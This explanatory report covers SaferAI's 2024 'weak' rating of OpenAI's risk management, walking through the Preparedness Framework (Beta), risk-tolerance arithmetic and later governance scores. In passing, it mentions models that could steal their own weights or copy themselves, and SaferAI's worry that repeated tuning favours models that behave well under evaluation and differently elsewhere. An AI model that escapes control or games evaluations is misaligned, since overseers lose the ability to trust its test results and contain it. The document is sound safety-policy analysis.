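# SaferAI's October 2024 "weak" rating of OpenAI's risk management

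## What did SaferAI rate, and how did OpenAI come out as "weak"?

On 2 October 2024 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how companies handle the dangers of AI, published its first ratings of AI developers. It graded their risk management on a scale from 0 to 5. Risk management is the process of identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, and keeping risk below that level. Chow (2024) reported the results for TIME in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2, and received the label "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the label "weak", Meta and Mistral AI received "very weak", and xAI finished last with 0.

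OpenAI's score was about 1.6. TIME printed neither that number nor any sub-scores for OpenAI, so the figure is best treated as approximate and the label as firm. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic was modest, and no company came near 4, the score above which SaferAI described risk management as strong. The difference between the two lower labels may have been larger than it sounds, since Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) put Google DeepMind's 2024 score at twice Meta's.

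SaferAI graded the companies' procedures, mostly as the companies had described them in public. It did not measure how dangerous any model was.

### SaferAI and its reasons for grading companies

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which started work in 2023. Besides rating companies, its staff help write rules and standards, including the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima Process, an international effort to agree on conduct for AI developers. Manifund, a website where grantmakers explain what they fund, lists Henry Papadatos, SaferAI's managing director, as working on the technical side of the ratings. According to the same page, the organisation's weaknesses were that many of the staff were junior and that the more experienced ones had mostly worked in neighbouring fields, such as aviation standards or risk management outside AI. That experience is arguably an asset,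 since SaferAI's central argument is that AI companies should borrow from those fields.

Most of SaferAI's money came from the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Chow. SaferAI does not publish a full list of its funders.

Campos told TIME that SaferAI made the ratings because AI was moving fast, risk management was not keeping up, and governments were not yet doing their own assessments. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had just vetoed a bill to regulate the industry. Campos hoped public grades would press companies to improve their internal processes and adopt principles already common in nuclear power, biosafety and aviation. Yoshua Bengio, a highly respected AI researcher, endorsed the ratings and wrote of the companies, "We can't let them grade their own homework."

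### What the companies had promised in Seoul

SaferAI graded companies from their documents, and in May 2024 the companies gained a new reason to write them. That month, sixteen companies, including all six that SaferAI later rated, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments were voluntary and covered the most capable general-purpose models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

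Each company's central promise was to state a threshold, the point at which a severe risk from a model becomes intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it. The company would explain how it chose that point, give concrete examples, and monitor how close its models were to it. It would also describe the measures, or mitigations, meant to keep its models below the threshold. If no mitigation could keep a model below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it at all.

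The companies promised to be accountable by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry all this out. They also promised to be transparent by reporting publicly on their progress, except for sensitive information, and by explaining how outsiders such as governments and academics are involved in assessing the risks.

SaferAI did not rate companies on whether they had kept these promises. The rating came four months before the deadline, so xAI, which scored 0 because it had published almost nothing on risk management, had not yet broken its promise to publish. The standards also differ. Under the Seoul text, companies may define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. SaferAI wanted companies to state how much risk they accept and derive the rest from that, so a company could meet the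 Seoul commitments in full and still get a poor grade.

### How the Preparedness Framework (Beta) worked

OpenAI released its 27-page *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, and it then served as the company's safety framework under the summit's commitments. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) quoted Aleksander Madry, who led the work at OpenAI, on its purpose: "We really need to have science." SaferAI based its grade of OpenAI mainly on this framework.

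The basic idea is to test what a model can do in a few dangerous areas, turn the results into a risk level, and use that level to decide what the company may do next. OpenAI tracked four areas and defined four levels for each, from "low", which meant roughly that the area was not yet a significant problem, to "critical", the maximum level of concern. The table below summarizes the definitions. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

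| Category | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time for key tasks | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in any software, or devises and executes new attacks from a bare goal |
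| CBRN | No more useful than textbooks and search engines | Helps existing experts to create a known threat | Helps an expert to develop a new threat, or someone with basic training to create a known one | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or completes the whole process without people |
| Persuasion | As persuasive as a low-quality article | As persuasive as typical human writing or conversation | As persuasive as a person who can change a whole country | Can get almost anyone to act against their own interest |
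| Model autonomy | Takes single actions on instruction | Chains many actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks on a small project | Does open-ended machine learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research fully on its own |

Each boundary between levels is a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI (2023) called its estimates of these levels speculative and expected to refine them. It also said that its list of categories was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns".

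Every model received two scores in each category. The pre-mitigation score describes the worst the model could do without safeguards. To find it, OpenAI's staff would test the base model with carefully tailored prompts, along with versions they had trained for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation score comes from running the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any real change in ability, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms that get more out of the same hardware.

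The two scores fed three rules, which OpenAI called safety baselines:

- If any category reached "high" before mitigation, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden its security so that nobody could steal the model and strip away its safeguards.
- OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was "medium" or below.
- OpenAI could develop a model further only if its post-mitigation score was "high" or below. Work that made the model safer could continue in any case.

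The score in a single category was enough to trigger a rule. For example, a model whose scores after mitigation were "low" in three categories and "high" in one could not be deployed.

### An imagined model under these rules

Suppose OpenAI is training a model, M. Early tests rate M "medium" in cybersecurity and "low" in everything else, with or without safeguards. No rule applies, so training continues.

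Effective compute then doubles, and the staff test again. For the CBRN category they use a design that OpenAI sketched in the Beta. One group of undergraduates with some biology coursework uses M and a search engine to write instructions for developing a biological agent, while a comparison group has only the search engine. The group with M does far better. Someone with basic training can now get meaningful help towards a known threat, so M's pre-mitigation CBRN score rises to "high".

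A "high" rating means OpenAI has to tighten security around M, perhaps by limiting access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a short list of people. OpenAI cannot release M as it stands, but it can keep training M because "high" is still within the limit for development.

To release M, OpenAI has to lower the post-mitigation score. It trains M to refuse dangerous questions, removes some material from the training data, and plans to offer M only to customers it trusts, which the Beta expressly allowed as a mitigation. The staff then repeat the tests on this safer version. OpenAI may deploy M if the result is "medium", but must keep it inside the company if the result is still "high". The pre-mitigation score remains "high" either way, so OpenAI must still guard the weights, since a thief could remove the refusals.

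Now suppose the staff forecast that M will score "critical" in cybersecurity in the next stage of training. By the time M reaches that level, OpenAI must have mitigations ready that bring it back to "high". OpenAI also needs dependable evidence that M will not begin critical-level tasks unless explicitly instructed to. If both conditions hold, development can continue, but OpenAI again cannot release M until further mitigations bring it down to "medium".

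The Beta includes a scenario much like this last step. Staff discover a better way of prompting and realise that a model will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has mitigations in place. A test schedule tied to compute alone would have missed this change, because it came from a prompting technique and not a bigger training run.

### Where SaferAI saw strengths and gaps in the rules

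Before it rated OpenAI, SaferAI had praised several parts of the company's framework in *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review it sent to OpenAI for feedback. It preferred the Beta's testing at every doubling of effective compute to Anthropic's testing at every fourfold increase, because a dangerous ability might plausibly appear over a threefold increase or less, and Anthropic's schedule could then miss it. Earlier research had found that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI also welcomed the forecasting of risks, the search for unknown ones, and organisational measures such as safety drills and the board's power to overrule the chief executive.

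SaferAI's doubts concern the point in M's story when a score comes down. The Beta required a lower score after mitigation but didn't make clear how OpenAI would achieve this. SaferAI described a naive method in which OpenAI would go back to the last saved version of the model, change something such as the mix of training data, and resume training until the model no longer crossed the threshold. It expected two problems. Changes late in training tend to be shallow, so the dangerous ability may remain. Repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes also favours models that happen to score low on the test, including, in the worst case, models that behave well under evaluation and differently elsewhere. M might also end up just below the threshold in every category, which SaferAI thought could be more dangerous than clearly crossing the threshold in one.

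SaferAI suggested that OpenAI use smaller training runs to predict when a dangerous ability would appear, so that it could build in mitigations from the start of the final run. SaferAI conceded that this method still needed research. It also asked for a policy on improvements after release, because better prompts and add-on tools can make a model more capable within a year than it was when tested. Anthropic had already committed to new tests every three months for this reason.

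The review is separate from the rating and contains no score, but it makes the "weak" label easier to interpret. SaferAI thought the Beta better than Anthropic's policy in several respects, yet later graded Anthropic higher. It compared particular provisions in the review, but measured each company against a full scheme of risk management in the rating.

### How SaferAI arrived at a score

SaferAI based that scheme on established practice in other industries and on what AI companies already did, and designed it to be compatible with the EU AI Act and the Hiroshima Process. It then turned the scheme into scales covering three dimensions, with scores from 0 for nonexistent practices to 5 for strong ones.

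Risk identification covers whether a company has found the relevant dangers. SaferAI expected a developer to study the existing literature and to discover new threats through open-ended red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous uses). The developer should then do risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to harm, so that it can estimate likelihood and severity. In the Beta, OpenAI listed four categories and promised to look for more. SaferAI criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic alike for lacking a systematic process for this.

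Under risk tolerance and analysis, a company should state how much risk it accepts, translate that level into capability thresholds paired with the mitigations they call for, and test often enough that no model crosses a threshold unnoticed. The Beta had substance here, with sixteen defined levels and a demanding test schedule, but it did not state the risk tolerance from which the levels were supposed to follow.

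For risk mitigation, SaferAI looked for concrete plans for safe deployment and containment, with evidence that they would be sufficient. For models too capable for ordinary tests to rule out danger, it also wanted the developer to provide assurance another way, by showing that the model had certain properties. The Beta contains little of this. OpenAI mostly listed things that its mitigations "might" include, such as refusals, restricted access or the removal of training data, and did not tie particular measures to particular thresholds. Its sample scorecard was only an illustration, with the letter X in place of test results.

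SaferAI left internal governance out of the 2024 score; *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) later made it a fourth component.

The researchers judged all of this from the companies' procedures and documents. TIME at first misstated SaferAI's method and corrected its article the same day. SaferAI had assessed the companies' red teaming procedures but had done no red teaming of its own. Under this method, a company that works carefully but publishes little will score badly, and SaferAI suspected that some developers were already estimating risks internally and keeping the numbers private because the numbers looked unserious. A company can also earn credit for a well-written promise before anyone knows whether it will keep it. Campos hoped xAI's score would be temporary and said that SaferAI could raise it once the company published something.

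OpenAI had published a detailed framework, so a lack of published information cannot be the main reason it scored near 1.6. The Beta contained definite rules, and SaferAI had praised some of them. But the rating scheme gave great weight to the reasoning that should come before such rules, and general risk tolerance was the area where SaferAI found the companies furthest from its standard.

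## Why did SaferAI fault OpenAI's risk tolerance?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) described what a model must be able to do to count as "high" or "critical", but not how likely or severe a harm OpenAI would accept. SaferAI considered defining this risk tolerance the most important part of risk management. Every company it rated fell furthest short in this area, so the criticism better explains why the whole field scored low than why OpenAI scored below Anthropic. Anthropic had promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but had not said what those levels were either.

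### The tolerance behind a capability threshold

A risk tolerance combines a probability with a severity, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage, while a capability threshold includes neither. When OpenAI allows itself to release a model rated "medium", it is judging that the remaining danger is small enough. That judgment sets a risk tolerance, even if no one wrote it down, and outsiders cannot see what it is.

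SaferAI illustrated the problem with a kind of conversation its staff had often had about Anthropic's safeguards. One person thinks the safeguards are too weak for a model of a given ability, because an attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of such an attack at about 5%. The first asks whether that is acceptable, and the second says yes, because nobody could get it much lower and doing nothing would be at least as risky.

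Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about how likely an attack is and how much risk is worth taking. More evidence could help settle the first question, but no test of a model can settle the second. A company that publishes only a capability threshold has answered both questions without disclosing its answers, so critics who think the threshold is too high have no estimate to challenge. SaferAI suspected that companies in this position would rely too much on a few experts and scenarios, and that competition would lead them to underestimate the risk.

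Siméon Campos and his colleagues also warned in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that safeguards adequate for today's models may not be enough for more capable ones. If a company has never set a risk tolerance, the risk can keep rising without the company breaking any of its own rules.

### How SaferAI would derive the thresholds

SaferAI did not want OpenAI to abandon capability thresholds. It wanted the company to work them out from a stated tolerance, in four steps:

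1. The developer states a tolerance, preferably as probability times severity per unit of time. If the severity is hard to quantify, it can describe a harmful scenario in words and put a limit on its probability, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
2. It models the risk by breaking each route to harm into steps and estimating the probability of every step.
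3. It uses these estimates to set pairs of thresholds. One is a level of capability, and the other is how well the mitigations must work once a model reaches that level.
4. It keeps measuring both. If the mitigations fall short of their threshold, development stops until they meet it.

Let *R(c, m)* be the estimated risk from a model with capability *c* and mitigations *m*, and let *T* be the risk tolerance. The developer has to ensure that *R(c, m) ≤ T*. Risk rises with capability and falls with better mitigations, so choosing *T* and *c* determines the weakest acceptable *m*. Likewise, a company that has published *c* and *m* has implicitly chosen a *T*. Campos and his colleagues observed that few mitigations exist for the most severe risks, so in practice developers would mostly have to limit capability.

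In their fictional example of a pair, if a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. To find such a link, a developer could use a Delphi survey, which collects and refines expert judgements over several rounds. The experts might say which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Most of this work doesn't require the finished model, so the developer can do it before the main training run, when there is less commercial pressure to release.

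SaferAI took the idea of a risk tolerance from older industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

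In both cases a public authority chose the number. Campos and his colleagues thought regulators should do this for AI too, through a democratically legitimate process. Until then they wanted companies to set their own tolerances after consulting the public, and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

### SaferAI's leak scenario, with numbers

In its January 2024 review of the Beta, SaferAI illustrated its point with a scenario in which an employee leaks a fully trained model and a terrorist uses it to create a new biological threat that kills 1% of the population. SaferAI proposed estimating the chance of a leak from data on comparable software companies, and the other quantities from expert opinion informed by tests of the model. It did not assign probabilities to the individual steps.

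The probabilities below are invented only to show the arithmetic. Assuming a world population of 8 billion, the attack would kill 80 million people. Each later step is conditional on the one before, so multiplying the three probabilities gives the yearly probability of the whole scenario. Multiplying that by 80 million gives the expected deaths per year.

| Invented case | Model leaks in a given year | A terrorist then attempts an attack with it | The attempt kills 1% of people | Whole scenario | Expected deaths per year |
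|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 800 |
| Better security | 0.2% | 5% | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80 |
| More capable model | 2% | 5% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 |
| More capable model, better security | 0.2% | 5% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 800 |

Suppose the company has stated that it accepts at most 100 expected deaths per year from this scenario, another invented figure. Only the second case is within this limit. The company can also work backwards from the limit to find the security it needs. The chance of a leak must be no more than 0.25% per year for the original model and no more than 0.025% for the more capable one. SaferAI wanted this kind of pairing between a level of capability and the level of protection it requires.

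An outsider could now dispute the company's specific figures. A security expert might say that 0.2% is far too optimistic for a company with thousands of employees, and a member of the public might say that 100 expected deaths is too many. OpenAI gave no such figures in the Beta.

Imprecise estimates can still be useful. SaferAI gave a range of 0.1% to 1% as an example of how uncertain an estimate might be. If that were the yearly probability of the whole scenario, the expected deaths would lie between 80,000 and 800,000. Both figures exceed the tolerance of 100, so the tenfold uncertainty makes no difference to the decision. It would matter if the range were, say, 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 250,000, because the expected deaths would then lie between 32 and 320, and the company could not tell whether it was within its tolerance.

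Expected deaths are also a crude measure. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 80 million people has the same expected deaths as the certain loss of 80, but many people would want far stronger protection against the former. A regulator could instead limit the probability of a disaster of a given size, as the aviation rule does. A real assessment would also have to add up the risk from many scenarios.

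### Other complaints about the thresholds

SaferAI told OpenAI that the limits for "high" and "critical" were often much too high. The Beta allowed OpenAI to train a model that could help an undergraduate make a biological weapon, which SaferAI thought unacceptable given OpenAI's security at the time. SaferAI recommended security as good as Google's for training any "medium" model, so that only attackers backed by a state could steal it, and military-level security for "high" models, to withstand a state spending billions on the theft. OpenAI had promised to harden its security at "high" but had not specified a standard like this. In the leak scenario, these recommendations would lower the first probability.

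Other readers had reached similar conclusions within days of the Beta's release. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, wrote that the document exceeded his expectations, but he thought the "critical" thresholds and the "high" threshold for autonomy were too high. In cybersecurity, for example, "critical" meant being able to exploit unknown flaws in all software, and he suggested replacing "all" with a majority or even a substantial percentage. He also proposed using a Delphi process to predict the size and likelihood of potential harms, similar to what SaferAI recommended a month later.

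Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, welcomed the Beta but withdrew most of his praise a day later because he had come to think that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching "critical" in any category. He still preferred the framework to having none.

The agreement among the three is some evidence for the complaint, but none of them supported it with an estimate of the risk at the existing thresholds. Like OpenAI, they relied on judgement. SaferAI acknowledged the difficulty and said the best way to argue about the limits would be to map capabilities to risks first.

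SaferAI and Mowshowitz also objected to the rules for a model that crosses a threshold. SaferAI found it unclear how OpenAI would bring a score back down. It suggested machine unlearning, which removes an ability from a trained model without further training, as one method. Mowshowitz objected to counting mitigations at all once a model had reached "critical", because the model could already be dangerous during training. He wanted OpenAI to stop whenever further development might take the model to that level before mitigation.

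SaferAI's complaint about risk identification also applies to risk tolerance, because an estimate of total risk leaves out any scenario that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's promise to look for "unknown unknowns" did not amount to a systematic method. Campos and his colleagues wanted developers to start from the known risks in the literature and exclude one only if scientists agreed that it was negligible or unlikely to apply. Developers would then use open-ended red teaming to find new risks. Such a search might find, for example, that a model that learned little about biology in training could still become dangerous if a user gave it a large amount of specialist material in a long prompt.

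### Are the numbers good enough to use?

The main objection to SaferAI's approach is that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. Ziosi and colleagues, who include three SaferAI staff members, note that there is little or no historical data on rare and severe AI harms. They also warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Campos and his colleagues conceded that existing methods could not rigorously show that a given set of mitigations keeps risk below a tolerance.

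That concession is awkward for an organisation that had marked companies down for lacking quantitative risk management, but it affects only part of the complaint. A company can state its risk tolerance even if the science is not good enough to show that it is within it. OpenAI could have stated in 2023 what yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack it would accept, while admitting that it could not yet measure the risk reliably.

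Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed a compromise four months before the ratings. They considered risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much, more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. OpenAI could have followed this advice by adding the reasoning behind its levels, without changing the structure of the Beta. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios, because modeling every possible risk would be extremely difficult.

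It is also hard to say what the tolerance should be. No regulator has set one for AI, and Ziosi and colleagues list the definition of acceptable risk among the field's open problems. A tolerance is easier to set in aviation, where planes make millions of similar flights and investigators can count the failures. AI models change every few months, and the people who might misuse them adapt. A company that named its own figure would also be telling the public how many deaths it was prepared to risk, which is probably enough to keep most companies silent.

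On the problem of uncertainty, SaferAI argued that nuclear power had started from a similar position. The first probabilistic estimates of reactor accidents were poor, but producing them forced experts to publish their methods and let outsiders criticise them, and the estimates improved over repeated rounds with regulators. The analogy is imperfect because engineers can measure the failure rates of a reactor's parts. Still, the nuclear industry's experience shows that an industry can learn from bad estimates if it publishes them, since outsiders can't correct estimates that a company keeps private.

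There has been some progress since. When it published the ratings, SaferAI announced a project to quantify the risk of cyberattacks carried out with AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe later work, co-written by SaferAI researchers, that breaks attacks into steps, estimates each step with and without AI, and combines the results. Researchers have applied this method to nine cybersecurity scenarios. OpenAI has also moved towards the standards of older industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it said it was working towards structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, but acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

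### What OpenAI has said about its own tolerance

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the OECD published that April, OpenAI said it evaluates risks by their likelihood and their potential impact on users, the public and OpenAI itself. It said it compares them with "defined risk thresholds" and sorts them into acceptable, needing mitigation, and unacceptable. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds in the report, though the process sounds close to what SaferAI asked for. It added that some risks, such as reputational or ethical harm, are hard to quantify and that it relies on expert judgement for these.

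The statement also concerns OpenAI's general business risk management, which covers legal compliance and reputation as well as safety. It does not show that OpenAI has a number for catastrophic harm. The report is consistent with SaferAI's suspicion that some companies were privately making such estimates, but does not confirm it.

OpenAI's public frameworks have since become more specific about severity. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the Beta, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but did not say what probability would be low enough, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 0% for a fully quantitative tolerance.

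In May 2026 OpenAI went further in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. The company said it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from CBRN threats, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and it promised not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it again defines the levels by what a model can do, without giving a probability of harm that OpenAI would accept.

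This gap had practical consequences in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach "critical" in cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had to decide how strong those safeguards needed to be, and it had published no risk tolerance that others could use to check its decision.

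## What did SaferAI say about governance and accountability at OpenAI?

The October 2024 score did not cover OpenAI's internal governance, meaning who makes safety decisions, who checks them, and what employees can do when they think a decision is wrong. SaferAI considered governance important but feared counting it twice, since a well-governed company should already score higher for finding risks, setting limits and carrying out mitigations. SaferAI planned to address this problem in the next version of its ratings.

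The "weak" rating therefore does not cover OpenAI's board or chief executive. SaferAI gave its views on them in its review of the Beta, about nine months before the rating, and in a study of company frameworks fourteen months after it. OpenAI had replaced the Beta by the time of the study, so the two documents concern different versions of its framework.

### Who decided whether a model was safe enough

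Under the Beta, OpenAI's Preparedness team measured and forecast dangerous capabilities and reported its findings. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body with members from several parts of the company, reviewed them and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then made the decision, which the board could reverse.

In May 2024 OpenAI added a Safety and Security Committee to its board. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), this committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company resolves any safety concerns. After a release, other teams monitor how people use the model, act against misuse, and tell the safety teams what they learn.

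This chain matters because the Beta's rules depended on a model's risk score, which people had to decide. Suppose the developers of M, the imagined model from earlier, train it to refuse dangerous biology questions. The Preparedness team retests it and finds that it still gives beginners some help, though less than before. The Safety Advisory Group thinks the remaining help is enough to keep M's post-mitigation score at "high", which would block its release. The chief executive disagrees and decides on "medium". OpenAI can now release M without breaking its own rules, unless the board steps in.

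### What SaferAI praised and requested in January 2024

SaferAI liked much of this structure. It welcomed the board's power to overrule the chief executive, the dedicated team overseeing the technical work, and the safety drills, which test how well a company's culture holds up in an emergency. It thought steps like these could bring OpenAI closer to being a "high reliability organisation", meaning one that successfully manages a dangerous and complex system.

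SaferAI mainly asked OpenAI to appoint some members of the Safety Advisory Group from outside the company, to reduce the group's blind spots. Colleagues tend to share assumptions, and they may find it awkward to delay a product that the rest of the company is waiting for. SaferAI did not ask for the group to have a veto, so the outside members could only have given advice.

SaferAI also wanted OpenAI to measure its safety culture with methods from fields such as nuclear safety. Repeated measurements would show whether the culture was improving, and SaferAI expected them to lead to practical changes, such as a safety culture interview for job applicants. It also asked OpenAI to set up rigorous incident reporting with other AI companies, covering models from planning through use after release. If one company found that a safeguard had failed, for example, the others could check their own models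 for the same fault.

### How OpenAI scored once governance counted

SaferAI made governance a quarter of the total score in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which it published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. The revised version gives OpenAI 35% for governance, compared with a median of 20% for the twelve companies. Anthropic scored 49%, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 38%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework.

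The scores are for version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The table shows the six areas that SaferAI assessed and how much each contributed to the governance score.

| Area | Weight | OpenAI | Anthropic | Credited at OpenAI | Missing or weak at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 28% | 44% | A clear procedure for deployment decisions | Named owners for each risk, a management risk committee |
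| Advisory and challenge functions | 20% | 48% | 39% | The Safety Advisory Group and the reports it receives | An executive risk officer, a central risk team |
| Audit | 20% | 25% | 50% | Outside checks on security | Internal audit, outside checks on whether OpenAI follows its framework |
| Board oversight | 20% | 45% | 50% | The Safety and Security Committee | An oversight body beyond the board |
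| Culture | 10% | 20% | 63% | A general commitment to safety, a policy for raising concerns | Safety drills, guaranteed protection for employees who speak up |
| Transparency | 5% | 53% | 72% | Public reporting on major deployments, a description of its governance | Details of what it shares with governments and other companies |

The reasoning behind these criteria comes from older industries, where companies separate the people who make decisions about risk from those who advise and challenge them. Internal auditors independently check that the arrangement works. This separation makes it harder for commercial pressure to override safety.

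OpenAI had some of the governance structures that SaferAI looked for. SaferAI gave its Safety Advisory Group 90%, the highest score for any company's advisory committee. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on its planned safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee also scored 90%, level with that of the South Korean company Naver.

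OpenAI scored 0% on five other criteria because SaferAI found no mention in the framework of a management risk committee, an executive risk officer, a central risk team, an internal audit function, or an oversight body beyond the board. The last two carry the most weight of the five. Each is worth a tenth of the governance score, so together they account for 20 of the 65 percentage points that OpenAI missed.

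The missing internal audit is probably the more serious of these two gaps. OpenAI promised regular outside audits of its security, but outside tests of its other safeguards only if it judged them warranted and good testers were available. It did not commit to an independent check of whether it followed the framework as a whole. Anthropic had promised such a review roughly once a year, although the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

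OpenAI is harder to fault for having no governance body beyond its board, because ten of the twelve companies scored 0% on this measure. Only Anthropic scored well, thanks to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that it consults on policy changes and informs about deployment decisions.

SaferAI also marked OpenAI down for its handling of emergencies, scoring it 25%. If a severe risk develops quickly, the Safety Advisory Group can speed up its review and its chair coordinates with leadership. Employees would know whom to call, but the process doesn't specify how the company would contain the danger.

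### What became of SaferAI's requests

Version 2 did little to meet SaferAI's requests of January 2024. OpenAI still described the Safety Advisory Group as a group of its own leaders. SaferAI gave OpenAI 10% for risk culture, crediting only employees' right to request summaries of test results and of the group's recommendations. It also gave OpenAI 10% for sharing information with other companies and governments, because OpenAI had mentioned them as sources of advice without saying what it would tell them.

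The last score may understate what OpenAI does in practice. OpenAI said in its February 2025 update that it shared intelligence with governments and other companies about attempts to abuse its models, and that the US and UK AI safety institutes had tested two of its models. Neither is quite what SaferAI asked for, since an incident reporting scheme would also cover OpenAI's own mistakes.

OpenAI did better on SaferAI's request that it publish evaluation results where possible. In version 2, it promised to disclose the scope of its testing, the results for each risk category and the reasons for its decision for each major deployment. SaferAI gave it 75% for this.

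OpenAI dropped its safety drills, a practice SaferAI had praised. It said it was giving drills a lower priority because it preferred to test its safeguards continuously through red teaming. SaferAI lowered OpenAI's score for the change, while the chipmaker Nvidia earned credit for promising regular drills. OpenAI's explanation is only partly convincing. Red teaming can show that a safeguard fails, but drills are what test whether staff know how to respond, and version 2 was already vague about how they should.

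### Did adding governance count it twice?

SaferAI's old worry was at least partly justified, because OpenAI's promise of outside security audits earned credit under both audit and risk mitigation, where SaferAI assessed how companies monitor their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to publish test results also counted in both places. The overlap is small in a scheme with 65 criteria, but it means that the governance score is not fully separate.

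Including governance also changed which company came first in 2025. OpenAI averaged about 33% across the other three parts of that year's scheme and Anthropic about 29%, but Anthropic finished one point ahead with governance included. In 2024, Anthropic scored higher without governance being counted.

### How easily employees can speak up

SaferAI gave OpenAI 25% for its "speak-up culture". Version 2 lets any employee raise concerns about violations through a separate company policy, but SaferAI found no guarantee of anonymity or protection from retaliation. Anthropic scored 90% after promising both and pledging not to use non-disparagement agreements, which ban criticism of a company, to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

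The *AI Safety Index*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, gave OpenAI more credit on this subject. It found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can therefore examine the policy and compare it with those of other industries. But OpenAI released it only after the media reported on the company's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, so the release was at least partly a response to embarrassment.

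These assessments are compatible, because a company can publish a policy that protects people poorly. SaferAI was also scoring the framework, so it probably gave no credit for protections that appeared only in the separate policy. The Institute's reviewers considered a wider range of evidence, including each company's structure and whistleblowing record, and still gave OpenAI a C- for governance and accountability. They gave an A- to Anthropic, which had not published its policy.

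The Future of Life Institute also urged OpenAI to rebuild the safety team capacity it had lost. SaferAI's scores would not reflect that loss, since a framework can stay the same while the people who carry it out leave. SaferAI had supplied the analysis of safety frameworks for the institute's index, so the two organisations were not working entirely independently, though a different part of the index covered whistleblowing.

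### Should leadership be able to override its safety advisers?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave OpenAI a C for governance and accountability and Anthropic a B. Its first recommendation to OpenAI was to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The index covered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and still listed version 2 as OpenAI's current framework.

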